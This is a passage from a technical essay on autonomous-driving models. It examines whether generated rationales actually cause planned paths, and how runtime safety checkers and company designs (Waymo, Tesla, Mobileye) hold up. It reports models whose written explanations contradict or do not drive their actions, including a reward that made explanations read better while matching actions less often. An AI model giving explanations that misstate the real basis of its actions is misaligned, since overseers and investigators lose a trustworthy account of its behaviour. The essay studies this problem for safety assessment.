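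| Standard scenes, 3 billion parameters, no route given | 0.976 m | 0.908 m |
| Standard scenes, 0.5 billion parameters, route given | 0.834 m | 0.794 m |
| Hard scenes, 0.5 billion parameters, route given | 0.994 m | 0.868 m |

The gain is largest in the hard scenes, at about 12%, where one would expect reasoning to help. *Accelerating Structured Chain-of-Thought in Autonomous Vehicles* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger gain with much longer rationales. In the smallest model, the average error over 6.4 seconds fell from 3.76 to 2.95 metres.

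Alpamayo-R1 also drove in closed loop, in 75 difficult simulated scenarios. It left the road in 11% of them (± 2), compared with 17% (± 3) for the path-only model. Close encounters with other road users fell from 4% (± 3) to 3% (± 2), a difference of less than one scenario, which NVIDIA cites as a 25% reduction. The average distance between incidents, counting only the encounters that were the car's fault, hardly changed, at 0.87 km compared with 0.86 km.

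Like the task ablations on UniAD and PARA-Drive, these comparisons are between separately trained networks. The gain may come from training on the labels rather than from the sentence itself, because the path-only model in the table was trained without those labels.

### Planning without text or images

Song and colleagues retrained a 7-billion-parameter model under different conditions. Their dataset has about 50,000 samples from nuPlan, a set of recorded real-world drives, with rationales written by GPT-4.1. The model also received text descriptions of the car's current state, past positions and navigation goal, which they call priors. In the closed-loop test, the other traffic followed its recorded movements.

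| What the model used | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score | Collisions within 3 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale, images and priors | 92.6 | 92.4 | 2.15% |
| Images and priors | 92.6 | 92.6 | 2.55% |
| Priors only | 92.9 | 92.5 | 2.45% |
| Rationale and images, priors without past positions | 82.8 | 87.9 | 5.09% |
| Rationale and images only | 54.6 | 79.2 | 6.58% |

A model that received no images and generated no rationale scored as well as the full model. Song and colleagues propose that the reasoning is a by-product of training and doesn't cause the plan. But this test can't show whether that holds for harder driving. A model without cameras can score 92.5, so most of the test doesn't require seeing the road, and a correct rationale has little opportunity to help. This is the same ego-status shortcut found on nuScenes, with the ego status supplied as text.

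The interventions on the trained model are more informative. Replacing the driving decision in the model's rationale with an incompatible one from another scene lowered the open-loop score only from 92.56 to 92.39. Replacing the images with a contradictory scene gave a score of 92.36. These scores are averages, so they don't show how far individual paths moved.

Another test mirrored the car's past sideways motion but left its current state and the images unchanged. The planned manoeuvre reversed direction. In every sample inspected, the text still gave correct reasons for, say, a left turn while the planned path turned right. The text and the path depended on different inputs within a single run of the model.

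Song and colleagues found that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, didn't repair the link between the text and the path. But they rewarded accurate positions, accurate speeds and correct formatting, not agreement between the text and the path, so their result is weak evidence about methods that train for agreement directly.

### Changing the words in a finished model

The most direct test comes from Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. They edited the text that each of four trained models had generated, then had the model produce the path again from the same images. They used 799 scenes from DriveLM and 349 recorded events from NVIDIA's PhysicalAI-AV dataset, with three random seeds.

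Some edits deleted the text or replaced it with meaningless filler of the same length. Others inserted a decision from another scene, used a language model to rewrite the original decision as a different one, or negated it with a template, so that "stop to yield to the pedestrian" became a statement that the path is clear. A control edit paraphrased the text without changing its meaning. The table gives the average shift of the path in centimetres after subtracting the shift caused by this control, and the last column gives the shift when the cameras were blanked.

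| Model and data | Deleted | Filler | From another scene | Rewritten | Negated | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 45 | 39 | 1 | 20 | 2 | 237 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 18 | 19 | 2 | −2 | 11 | 241 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 67 | 44 | 11 | 26 | 4 | 258 |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 22 | 3 | 7 | 48 | 10 | 324 |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.5 | 10 | 48 | 64 | 60 | 328 |

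AutoVLA and ORION responded more to the absence of text than to its meaning. On DriveLM, filler moved AutoVLA's path by 39 centimetres, while a decision from a different scene moved it by one centimetre. The paraphrase and filler controls show that AutoVLA's path depends mostly on having some normal-looking text where the reasoning would be. A tester who only deleted the text would have wrongly concluded that the path depends on the reasoning itself.

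Alpamayo-1.5 did respond to changes in meaning. All three changes of decision moved its path by about half a metre or more, up to 19% of the effect of blanking the cameras. Blanking removes the whole scene, so it should have a much larger effect, but the shifts are also small in absolute terms. The end of the path moved by 2.1 metres on average when the decision was rewritten. For a car at 50 km/h, the difference between carrying on and stopping hard is about 75 metres after 6.4 seconds. Many of the edited decisions concerned small swerves or slow traffic, where smaller shifts are expected. Results for the braking scenes alone would be much more useful to an assessor.

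Deleting Alpamayo-1.5's text moved its path by only half a centimetre more than paraphrasing it did. Wrong text can change the path, but the model produces nearly the same path with no text. This is consistent with rationales improving driving mainly through training, but it does not prove that training explains the gains in NVIDIA's paper, which come from earlier and smaller models.

A planner is sometimes right to keep the same path when the text changes. If the text wrongly says the road is clear but the cameras show a pedestrian, the car should still brake. A planner that obeyed every false sentence would score perfectly on these tests but be dangerous. However, the more a planner uses the images directly to correct for bad text, the less we can learn from an accurate sentence about why the car braked.

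Kim and colleagues found further signs that text and driving depend on partly different parts of the model when they pruned Alpamayo-1.5, removing parameters to make it smaller. In the later layers, the parts most important for generating text were often not those most important for the path. With 24% of the parameters removed, models pruned with the strongest rival methods drove about as well as theirs but lost far more of their ability to answer questions about driving scenes. At 30%, the rival models' reasoning collapsed and their driving also got much worse. Pruning damages many things at once, so the result at 30% can't show whether the broken text caused the worse driving.

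### Removing the object that the text names

When a rationale named an object as the reason for a manoeuvre, Manalu and colleagues also erased the object, its shadow and its reflections from every camera view and ran the model again. They prepared 157 such cases for Alpamayo-1.5, 164 for Alpamayo-R1 and 104 for AutoVLA.

The new text never described the erased object as still present. This is good evidence that the objects in the text come from the images rather than from patterns learned in training. But the planned path didn't always follow the new text. In one case, Alpamayo-1.5's text first cited a stopped truck as the reason to nudge right. With the truck erased, the text cited a vehicle entering from the right as the reason to nudge left, but the planned path stayed about the same. Manalu and colleagues don't report how often this happened.

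*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) compares answers and planned paths across many models. It has 7,285 questions about what does, could or doesn't affect the car, and 1,000 reference paths for altered scenes. One question asks whether the car would need to brake if a person stepped onto the crossing ahead, and then asks for the path. The best of 13 models answered 70.6% of the questions correctly, and four did worse than chance. Accuracy on the questions didn't correlate with accuracy on the paths. When a question described a change to the scene, the models usually overreacted or left the planned path unchanged.

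With so few models, only a strong correlation would have been detectable. The benchmark also describes the pedestrian in words and prompts Alpamayo for coordinates as text, which isn't how that model normally produces a path. The benchmark's results are better evidence about the models' answers than about how a car would respond to a pedestrian its cameras can see.

### Training for agreement

NVIDIA's paper acknowledges that a model trained only to imitate the labels may give explanations that contradict its path. To reduce this, its researchers added a stage of reinforcement learning with a consistency reward. A program converts the planned path into simple actions, such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer left", and extracts the intended behaviour from the text. The reward is 1 if the two match in both speed and steering and 0 otherwise. Another reward comes from an AI model that grades the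 text from 0 to 5 against a reference explanation, and a third penalises collisions and jerky motion. The researchers tested these on a model with 0.5 billion parameters:

| Training | Text grade | Consistency | Path error | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3.1 | 0.62 | 2.12 m | 6.9% |
| With text reward | 4.5 | 0.53 | 2.19 m | 5.8% |
| With text and consistency rewards | 4.5 | 0.85 | 1.92 m | 6.2% |
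| With text, consistency and safety rewards | 4.4 | 0.83 | 1.94 m | 3.7% |

Rewarding only the quality of the text made the explanations much better, but they agreed less with the model's path. An assessor who graded only the explanations would therefore have preferred this model, even though its text was a poorer guide to its driving. The consistency reward fixed the disagreement and brought the model's path closer to the human one, but close encounters fell sharply only with the safety reward.

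Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) address the same problem in *Unifying Language-Action Understanding and Generation for Autonomous Driving*. Their example is a model whose text output describes a lane change to the left, but which then stays in its lane. Their own model, LinkVLA, uses one vocabulary of tokens for words and positions on the road. They train it to produce a path from an instruction and also the instruction from a path.

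### Why agreement doesn't establish a cause

A consistency score of 0.85 means that the stated behaviour matched the planned behaviour in 85% of cases. The score doesn't cover the stated reason. If the planned path slows down, NVIDIA's program would give the maximum score to both "slow down for the pedestrian" and "slow down for the red light".

The score also can't be used to tell whether the text influences the path, the path influences the text, or neither. Like a displayed box and a plan, the text and the path may be produced separately from the same latent features and agree every time without affecting each other. Training can also raise the score by changing the text to fit the path that the model was going to plan anyway. LinkVLA's second task, producing text from a given path, teaches that skill. Some agreement is also due to chance. If 80% of the texts and 80% of the paths amount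 to "carry on", and the two are unrelated, they still agree in 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of cases.

AutoVLA's text usually agrees with its planned path but has little influence on it. On DriveLM, Manalu and colleagues found 202 scenes in which the text stated a move to the left or right, and the path ended on the stated side in 187 of them. When they put another scene's decision into the text, the path barely changed. The agreement may come from the driving instruction that AutoVLA also receives, since an instruction to turn left could produce both the words and the turn.

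Alpamayo-1.5 had the opposite result. Its text had more influence than AutoVLA's, but its path ended on the stated side in only 71 of 155 scenes, and Alpamayo-R1's did in 59 of 121. These figures probably overstate how often the text and path conflict, because Alpamayo's stated manoeuvres include small nudges within the lane. On a road that bends left, a car that nudges right will still end up to the left of where it started. Measuring the path from the centre of the lane would be fairer. Even so, "left" and "right" in these texts were almost no help in predicting where the path would end.

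When NVIDIA trains the explanation and the path to agree, the vision-language model also produces the path as discrete tokens, so that reinforcement learning can adjust the words and the path together. On the road, the action expert produces the path instead. An assessor who receives a consistency score should ask which of the two paths was scored.

### Claims that the traces are auditable

NVIDIA markets written explanations as safety evidence. Its *What are the top AV development tools for manufacturers* (2026) presents Alpamayo as a tool for manufacturers who need interpretable outputs for safety certification. NVIDIA promises that engineers can "audit exactly why an AI made a specific driving decision" and that every decision comes with an auditable trace.

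Engineers can audit the text by storing it, reading it and comparing it with the video. The tests on Alpamayo-1.5 don't support the stronger claim that the text records exactly why the car acted. Deleting it left the path almost unchanged, so in ordinary use most of what determines the path must come from elsewhere in the cache. NVIDIA's own research paper is more careful, and treats agreement between reasoning and action as something that training has to improve and tests have to measure.

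A manufacturer who wants to use rationales in a safety case could run the test suggested in the survey on chain-of-thought. Removing a critical object from the rationale should change the path in a predictable way, and changing irrelevant words should not. The manufacturer would have to test the released version of the model and report the results for braking scenes separately. Passing would show that the rationale can affect the path. To show that the rationale is the main reason for the path, the manufacturer would also have to rule out that the model derives the path directly from the images.

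### Generation time, missing text and unnamed hazards

A rationale takes time to generate. Those used by Gu and colleagues are 300 to 500 tokens long, with separate fields for weather, lanes, traffic signs and up to four critical objects. Their smallest model took 9.2 seconds to generate one. Generating independent fields in parallel cut this to 2.2 seconds, still far longer than the 0.8 seconds the car has before it must brake for the pedestrian behind the van.

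Alpamayo-R1 is fast enough for real-time driving. On a powerful graphics processor it takes 99 milliseconds in total, 70 of them to generate about 40 tokens of text. But 40 tokens is only a sentence or two, which is too short to fully describe a busy street.

This gives engineers a reason to leave text generation out of the car. NVIDIA suggests as future work that models reason only in critical or ambiguous scenes, and AutoVLA already switches between fast and slow modes. A car that reasoned selectively would give no explanation when the network wrongly judged a scene to be simple. Other designs keep the language model but pass on its conclusions as latent vectors, which an assessor can read no more easily than UniAD's queries. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes systems in which a slow language model gives a fast planner either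 written guidance or "structured latent intents".

Short rationales also leave out hazards by design. NVIDIA's labelling rules allow at most one decision about speed and one about steering, include only the factors behind those decisions, and give priority to the immediate cause. If the car is following a slow vehicle past the parked van, a good label mentions the slow vehicle. The text would be the same whether or not the network had detected a person at the kerb, so an assessor can't treat a pedestrian's absence from the text as a missed detection.

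The object-removal test can't find these omissions either, because it erases only objects the rationale names. Testers could instead erase objects the rationale doesn't name. If the path changes, the rationale left out something that affected the plan. Manalu and colleagues didn't try this, but their editing tools would allow it.

### Debugging and incident review

Supporters of rationales can reply that the text is useful to engineers even if it isn't a perfect causal account. The objects it names seem to come from the images, so a wrong description can reveal a perception problem. NVIDIA gives the example of an early version that described an ordinary drive behind a red car as it approached construction barriers. An engineer can search thousands of hours of logs for sentences like that much more easily than for a pattern in latent features. People can also check a sentence without knowing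 how the network works.

This is a good argument for keeping the text, and it depends only on the weaker claim that the text often reflects what the network has registered. The rationale then serves as a diagnostic display. Contradictions between the text and the path are also worth logging, although a simple left-or-right comparison would have flagged 84 of Alpamayo-1.5's 155 scenes, too many for engineers to investigate individually.

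Incident review needs more care, because investigators want to know the cause. If the car hits a pedestrian and the logged explanation is "keep speed since the lane is clear", the network may have failed to register the pedestrian, or it may have registered the pedestrian, planned badly and produced a sentence that fits the plan. These faults need different repairs. Investigators can treat the explanation as a first hypothesis and test it by replaying the moment, provided the manufacturer has kept the images, the car's motion data, the random seed and the exact model version. They can insert a correct sentence and see whether the car brakes, then restore the original sentence and make the pedestrian easier to see in the images.

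## Checking the plan against predicted hazards while driving

If the planner doesn't use a predicted box, the box has no effect on where the car goes. Engineers can change this by adding a checker, a separate program that compares each new plan with the predicted boxes or occupancy and intervenes when they conflict. PARA-Drive makes this possible because engineers can run its extra heads just for safety checks. UniAD's occupancy step is a weaker version because it shifts the plan but never rejects it. Companies that sell learned planners often add this kind of safety layer.

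### How a checker works

*Argus* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) adds a checker to UniAD, VAD and TCP without retraining them. For each frame, the checker lists the road users and obstacles near the car and projects their positions three seconds ahead. It assumes that pedestrians keep their speed and heading, and that vehicles keep their current steering and acceleration. It enlarges the projected bounding boxes to allow for forecasting errors, then moves the car's own box along the plan. The frame counts as a warning if the car's box overlaps another and the predicted collision isn't moving further into the future. After four warnings in five frames, a rule-based driver takes over. It steers around stationary obstacles, slows for moving ones, and hands control back after 20 frames without a warning.

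Each of these settings trades missed hazards against false alarms, and so does the confidence threshold that a detected object must pass.

The time horizon must be at least as long as the car takes to stop, which is two seconds for hard braking from 50 km/h. With a one-second horizon, the checker would find the conflict with the pedestrian only 14 metres away, exactly the braking distance. *AutoAgent0* (2026) describes another checker, which solves this by extending the horizon to the stopping time plus half a second. But forecasts get less accurate the further ahead they look, so a longer horizon also produces more false alarms.

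Waiting for several warnings before taking over filters out brief errors. On ten test routes with UniAD, acting on every warning caught all the violations, but only 30% of the takeovers were necessary. Waiting for eight warnings in ten frames raised that share to 60% but missed half of the violations. Waiting for four warnings in five frames caught all the violations, and 67% of the takeovers were necessary. These percentages are based on only a handful of events.

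Argus needed about 365 milliseconds to assess a frame on the test computer. At that rate, a real car would take about 1.5 seconds to collect four warnings, but it has only 0.8 seconds in the example of the pedestrian behind the van.

### InterFuser's safety controller

*Safety-Enhanced Autonomous Driving Using Interpretable Sensor Fusion Transformer* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes InterFuser, which has a built-in controller that checks the plan against predicted hazards. Its network combines data from three cameras and a lidar in a shared encoder and decoder. Three parallel heads produce waypoints for the car, a map of nearby objects, and traffic information such as the colour of the light ahead. The waypoint head doesn't take the finished map as input, so the finished map affects driving only through the controller.

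The map covers 20 metres ahead and 10 metres to each side, in one-metre cells. Each cell holds the probability that an object is there, along with its position, size, heading and speed. The controller accepts an object if the probability exceeds 0.9, or if the probability exceeds 0.5 and is higher than in the neighbouring cells. The lower threshold catches objects whose probability is spread over several cells because their position is uncertain, but the controller would still ignore a pedestrian with a probability of 0.4.

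The controller then projects the objects' recent movement forward and calculates how far the car can safely drive along its path. It chooses the highest speed v₁ for the next half-second that satisfies two conditions:

(v₀ + v₁) × T ≤ s₁

(v₀ + v₁) × T + (v₁ + v₂) × T ≤ s₂

Here v₀ is the current speed, v₂ is the speed after one second, T is 0.5 seconds, and s₁ and s₂ are the safe distances after half a second and one second, each reduced by a two-metre margin. The speed can change by at most 2 m/s in each half-second. As written, the formula uses double the distance the car would cover, which adds a further margin.

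Suppose the car is moving at 4 m/s and a stopped vehicle blocks its path eight metres ahead. Subtracting the margin leaves six metres, so the controller lowers the speed to 3.3 m/s. If the car were moving at 6 m/s instead, no permitted speed would satisfy both conditions, so an assessor should check what the code does in that case. The controller also makes an emergency stop for a stop sign or a light that isn't green, but it never changes the steering.

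Shao and colleagues tested the model with and without the controller on ten CARLA routes of one to two kilometres, where pedestrians and cyclists often emerge from hidden places:

| Measure | Without controller | With controller |
|---|---|---|
| Driving score | 43.9 ± 4.7 | 51.6 ± 3.4 |
| Route completion | 96.3% ± 5.2 | 88.9% ± 2.5 |
| Infraction score | 0.46 ± 0.06 | 0.59 ± 0.05 |
| Collisions with vehicles per km | 0.13 ± 0.10 | 0.09 ± 0.05 |
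| Collisions with pedestrians per km | 0.02 ± 0.01 | 0 |
| Collisions with fixed objects per km | 0.05 ± 0.03 | 0.01 ± 0.01 |
| Red-light violations per km | 0.10 ± 0.02 | 0.02 ± 0.02 |

The clearest gain is at red lights, where violations fell by four-fifths. The network had evidently detected most of these lights, but its waypoints still led through them, and the controller had to stop the car. This is good evidence that a checker can act on an output that the planner fails to use. The evidence on collisions is weaker, because the fall in vehicle collisions is within the spread between runs, and 0.02 pedestrian collisions per kilometre is about one collision in every three passes over the routes.

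The car also completed less of each route. With a wider margin and a lower speed limit, the infraction score improved further and route completion fell again.

These results come from a car that never exceeds 6.5 m/s (about 23 km/h). Hard braking from that speed takes three metres, so a one-second horizon is enough. At 50 km/h, one second would be too short, and a pedestrian 25 metres ahead would be outside the map.

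InterFuser ranked first on CARLA's public leaderboard in June 2022. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) tested InterFuser and three other models in critical situations where safe driving was still possible, such as crossing a priority road ahead of an approaching vehicle. They found safety failures in all four models, including collisions and departures from the road, and concluded that the leaderboard reveals such hazards poorly.

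### Checkers around other planners

Adding Argus to UniAD raised the driving score on Bench2Drive from 44.6 to 68.6 and cut collisions from 10.7 to 4.9 per kilometre. The success rate on the emergency-braking routes rose from 20% to 65%. In one example, which closely resembles the van case, a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked vehicle at night. UniAD alone hits the person at 5 m/s, but with Argus the car stops in time.

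When Wang and colleagues gave Argus perfect scene data from the simulator, the car still collided 3.9 times per kilometre. Most of the remaining crashes therefore probably have causes other than missed objects, such as poor forecasts or poor reactions by the rule-based driver.

Researchers at the Dutch institute TNO and two universities built a checker for TransFuser++ (TF++). The checker, described in *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (Janssen, Braat and colleagues, 2026), calculates a risk value for every point on the planned path. Nearby road users, lane boundaries and right-of-way rules add to this value. If the highest value exceeds 0.7, a second planner takes over and searches for the path with the lowest risk. The researchers call this a dual-process approach, after the psychological theory that people use fast intuition for routine matters and slower reasoning for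 unfamiliar ones.

In 160 simulated encounters with a car or ambulance running a red light, TF++ hit the other vehicle 48 times without the checker and 5 times with it. But in 7 other encounters with the checker, the second planner planned a sharper turn than the car could make, and the car hit a tree or fence. A newer version of TransFuser, with no checker, hit the other vehicle 8 times and never hit a tree or fence, so a better planner did at least as well as the older one with a checker.

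The test also provides little evidence about missed detections. The checker used TF++'s bounding boxes, but the simulator supplied the true speeds, lanes and map, and identified the ambulances. The system ran slower than real time and could not check beyond the planned path, which is 12.5 metres long, shorter than the braking distance from 50 km/h.

### Why the planner and the checker fail together

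A checker is useful only if it works when the planner fails. For a hazardous encounter:

P(both fail) = P(planner fails) × P(checker fails, given that the planner has failed)

If the planner and the checker each fail on 1 encounter in 1,000 and their failures are independent, both fail on 1 encounter in a million. But if the checker fails on half of the encounters where the planner fails, both fail on 1 in 2,000, which is 500 times as often.

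Such joint failures are likely when the planner and the detection head share a backbone, the part of the network that computes their common features. If those features contain no trace of a pedestrian in dark clothes, the detection head can't draw a box around the pedestrian and the planner can't brake in response. The checker then finds no conflict between the plan and the boxes.

InterFuser's failures fit this explanation. Shao and colleagues attribute 45% of them to undetected objects, 15% to inaccurate detections and 15% to misread traffic lights, so the controller had wrong information in three-quarters of the failures. By contrast, most of the colliding plans that Xiong and colleagues examined involved road users that the model had detected. The two studies count failures differently, but one would expect undetected objects to account for a larger share once a checker is in place. The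 checker catches plans that ignore a detected object, so the remaining failures are mostly perception failures. For the same reason, a checker that uses the model's own heads can help a poor planner much more than a good one.

Separate networks don't guarantee independence either. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) reports a correlation close to 0.6 between the errors of image classifiers, even with separate data, designs and training runs. For two networks with the same low error rate, the correlation is almost equal to the share of one network's errors that the other repeats, so the one-half in the example isn't too pessimistic. But the experiments used small academic image sets, so the figure for pedestrians on a street could be quite different.

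Assuming that parts of a system fail independently greatly reduces the testing needed. By Gottschalk and colleagues' formulas, showing with 95% confidence that a system fails on fewer than 1 encounter in a million takes about three million encounters without a failure. If two parts are independent, each needs only to be shown to fail on fewer than 1 encounter in 1,000, which takes about 3,700 encounters per part. Mobileye's *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) relies on approximate independence between sensor systems for this reason, although it acknowledges that fog, heavy rain and snow affect both cameras and lidar.

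### A checker with its own sensors

Argus has its own detection network, BEVFormer, so it can find objects that are missing from the planner's features. But BEVFormer also works from camera images, and UniAD's encoder has the same basic design. Low sun shining into the cameras could therefore make both miss the same object.

AutoAgent0 goes further. Its planner, SparseDriveV2, uses six cameras, and the checker adds another camera, two lidars, four radars and a separate detector. The researchers tested it on Fail2Drive, a CARLA benchmark whose unusual hazards include animals crossing the road and a wall painted to look like a road:

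| System | Collisions per route | Successful routes |
|---|---|---|
| Planner alone | 0.445 | 63.4% |
| With a checker that brakes | 0.095 | 60.0% |
| With detections also cross-checked | 0.050 | 74.0% |
| With recovery manoeuvres as well | 0.145 | 83.4% |
| The same, with perfect scene data | 0.110 | 90.3% |

The basic checker prevented almost four-fifths of the collisions, but the car got stuck more often. Recovery manoeuvres, such as reversing or passing an obstacle, got it moving again but led to more collisions. A vision-language model selects these manoeuvres and typically takes more than four seconds to respond. The simulator pauses during that time, and the paper acknowledges that the results don't demonstrate real-time protection.

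The same checker also ran with UniAD and BridgeDrive. The checker uses an adapted version of BridgeDrive's detector, and it eliminated only 35% of BridgeDrive's failed routes, compared with 54% of UniAD's and 55% of SparseDriveV2's. Sharing a detector could explain this gap if it makes the checker and planner fail together. But BridgeDrive is also the strongest of the three planners, so its remaining failures may be harder to prevent.

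### Evidence for the checker itself

An assessor should ask for the checker's miss rate on encounters where the planner has failed. The checker's average detection score is a poor substitute, because the planner handles most objects in a test set correctly. Testers can collect the planner's failures in simulation, run the checker on each and count how often it fails to intervene in time. If the checker catches all of 100 independent failures, testers can be 95% confident that its miss rate on failures like these is below about 3%. They have to repeat the test after retraining the planner, because the new planner will fail in different situations.

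Argus's results come close to this measure. On average, 5.8% of violations had no takeover in the preceding three seconds. But the planners in that test failed very often, and a better planner would leave the checker with harder cases. A takeover also counted as correct even if it came too late to prevent the violation. Argus took over before about 95% of UniAD's violations but reduced its collisions by only 54%.

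Evaluations should report the rate of false braking separately, per kilometre or per hour. About 36% of Argus's takeovers were unnecessary, and 31% were still unnecessary with perfect scene data, so most of these false alarms don't come from faulty detection. The percentage would be far higher in ordinary traffic, where real hazards are rare. If a checker brakes wrongly once every 100 km and the planner makes a dangerous mistake once every 100,000 km, there are 1,000 false alarms for every useful intervention.

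*Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) recommends reporting how often a system uses its fallback alongside its collision rate, because a robot that stays safe only by repeatedly stopping isn't useful. With AutoAgent0's checker at its strictest setting, collisions on 34 routes fell to zero, but the car ran out of time on 12 of them, compared with 2 at the normal setting.

The fallback also needs its own closed-loop tests, including of the moment when it returns control to the planner. An intervention can replace one crash with another, as happened with the trees and fences in Janssen and colleagues' test. The fallback's assumptions about the vehicle need checking too. For example, the speed formula in Argus's rule-based driver assumes a braking rate of 20 m/s², almost three times what a car achieves on a dry road. Engineers would have to retune the formula and repeat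 the tests before relying on it in a real vehicle.

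## What companies build: two-stage and single-network systems

UniAD's code is public, so anyone can trace which inputs its planner uses. Companies that sell driving systems rarely publish their code, so an assessor has to start from their talks, blog posts and launch announcements, which often use the same words for different designs.

A two-stage system connects a learned perception network to a learned planning network through an interface that engineers define. A single-network system uses one network, trained to turn sensor data into a path. Companies call both designs end-to-end. According to Understanding AI, Dragomir Anguelov, Waymo's head of research, thinks the phrase describes a training strategy, in which engineers use planning errors to adjust every part of the system, however many parts it has. Yoshida reports that some engineers distinguish "monolithic" from "modular" end-to-end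 systems, but this line is also hard to draw. Koopman counts one large transformer with a perception head and a planning head as modular, though another engineer could reasonably call it a single network.

The kind of information passed to the planner matters more to an assessor than the number of networks. If the planner receives only boxes, lanes and forecasts, a tester can feed it made-up boxes, as in a modular stack. If it also receives latent features, a two-stage system can have the same leakage as a single network, because the planner can use information that doesn't appear in the boxes, lanes or forecasts.

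### Waymo

Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service, has described its system in more detail than most companies. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (December 2025) describes a "foundation model" with three parts. A sensor fusion encoder combines camera, lidar and radar data to produce objects and latent features. A vision-language model, trained using Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle on a road with clear lanes. A world decoder uses both sets of outputs to produce the car's path, forecasts for other road users, a map, and signals for checking the path. Tsui (2026), in *ML at Waymo*, shows the same layout and lists rationales among the language model's outputs.

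Latent features pass between these parts, and planning errors pass back through the same connections during training. The system also produces readable outputs, such as objects and parts of the road map. Waymo lists three uses for them, none of which is producing the plan: checking plans while the car drives, running simulations efficiently, and giving clear feedback in evaluation and training. The encoder does send objects to the decoder, but Understanding AI suspects they arrive as learned vectors instead of boxes, because an earlier Waymo research paper represented objects that way. Such a vector would resemble a query in UniAD.

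Understanding AI also lists easier validation as a reason to keep the parts separate. If engineers know what is in a scene, they can check whether the encoder found it. This makes perception easier to test, but Waymo still can't make the argument available for a modular stack, because a correct list of objects doesn't show what else the decoder received.

A separate validation layer on the car restores part of that argument. In August 2026, Waymo described the layer as independent and AI-based. It checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws, and acts as a "hard backstop" if a path breaks a limit or risks a collision. If it works as described, the readable outputs can constrain the plan even if the decoder never uses them to produce it.

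The December account raises doubts about how independent the validation layer is. The foundation model produces the objects that Waymo says make validation possible, and its decoder also supplies validation signals. If the encoder misses the pedestrian behind the van, the plan and the check could both fail. The layer may have other sources of information, but neither account describes any.

Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) quotes Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, as saying that even the best AI models "still hallucinate" and that a car can't click refresh. Hallucination is a good reason to have a checker, but the checker's learned parts can hallucinate too.

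Waymo's evaluation may have a similar weakness. Waymo uses a separate model, called the Critic, to review the driving so that the driving model doesn't evaluate itself. But Waymo adapts the driving model, the simulator and the Critic from the same foundation model, so all three could handle the same unusual hazard badly. The car also runs smaller "student" models that Waymo trains to imitate large "teacher" models, so an assessor should ask for the student's detection results.

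### Tesla

Tesla uses a single network. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) reports that version 12 of its Full Self-Driving (FSD) software, released in 2024, replaced thousands of lines of rule-based code. In *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, Elluswamy (October 2025) said the network can still produce readable outputs, including occupancy, objects, traffic lights, road boundaries and answers in plain language. But Elluswamy said only the control actions matter in the car and "everything else is auxiliary".

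In a February talk, *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, Elluswamy (2026) added that engineers can attach such readable outputs during training, detach them when the car drives, and also use them for debugging.

Elluswamy nevertheless said in October 2025 that Tesla's intermediate outputs give "some guarantees around the safety of the entire system". In a June 2026 talk, Elluswamy compared them to reasoning traces. If the car parks too close to another car, for example, engineers can check whether the network misjudged the geometry. Such checks may well help them find faults, but can't guarantee safe driving. UniAD detected most of the vehicles it drove into, and Tesla's description doesn't rule out the same mismatch between detection and driving.

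Tesla's network sends a control command 36 times a second, or about every 28 milliseconds. Elluswamy acknowledges that the car can't produce all the extra outputs in that time. After a crash, investigators may have to generate some of these outputs by running the recorded video through the network again. They would need the exact software version the car was running, and they couldn't treat the result as a log of what the car produced at the time.

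Elluswamy acknowledges the risk of causal confusion. Tesla estimates that 30 seconds of sensor data amount to about two billion tokens, which the network must reduce to a steering value and an acceleration value. It could wrongly learn to brake in response to shaking tree branches. Tesla's main remedy is to train on rare events collected from its large fleet. The talks include no measurements of which objects the trained network responds to.

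Tesla has a tool that could test what the driving model's plan depends on. A separate network generates video for all eight cameras, and engineers can make one car in an ordinary motorway scene cut in while the rest stays the same. This intervention on the input can show whether the driving responds to that car. Elluswamy showed selected examples but gave no success rates. In one replay of a near miss with a pedestrian, the generated scene was missing a stop sign. Elluswamy considered this unimportant for that test, but such an unintended change would spoil a test of what the plan depends on.

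Elluswamy described two chips that run copies of the networks and "sort of cross check each other". This protects against a hardware failure but offers little protection against a learned mistake, since two identical networks given the same images should make the same mistake. The talks include no mention of a separate program that can block the network's action.

### Mobileye

Mobileye defends a design with more engineered structure, and its safety layer consists of written rules. The company set them out in its 2017 paper on a formal model of safe driving, under the name Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. One rule gives the minimum gap to a vehicle ahead:

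minimum gap = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / (2b) − u² / (2B)

Here v is the car's speed, u is the speed of the vehicle ahead, and ρ is the car's response time. During that time the car might still accelerate at up to a. It then brakes at b or harder, while the vehicle ahead brakes at no more than B. If the result is negative, the minimum gap is zero.

Suppose both vehicles are travelling at 50 km/h, ρ is 0.5 seconds, and a, b and B are 2, 4 and 8 m/s². The minimum gap is about 23 metres. If the vehicle ahead has already stopped, the gap rises to about 35 metres.

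The rule takes a distance and two speeds, so it can't work without readable outputs. A regulator can also inspect and dispute the values of ρ and b, the kind of transparency Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua called for in 2023. But the rule can't account for a vehicle that perception has missed. For Mobileye, the most useful evidence would therefore be how often its perception misses a vehicle or gets its distance wrong, and how often its separate sensor systems make the same error.

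### NVIDIA and Wayve

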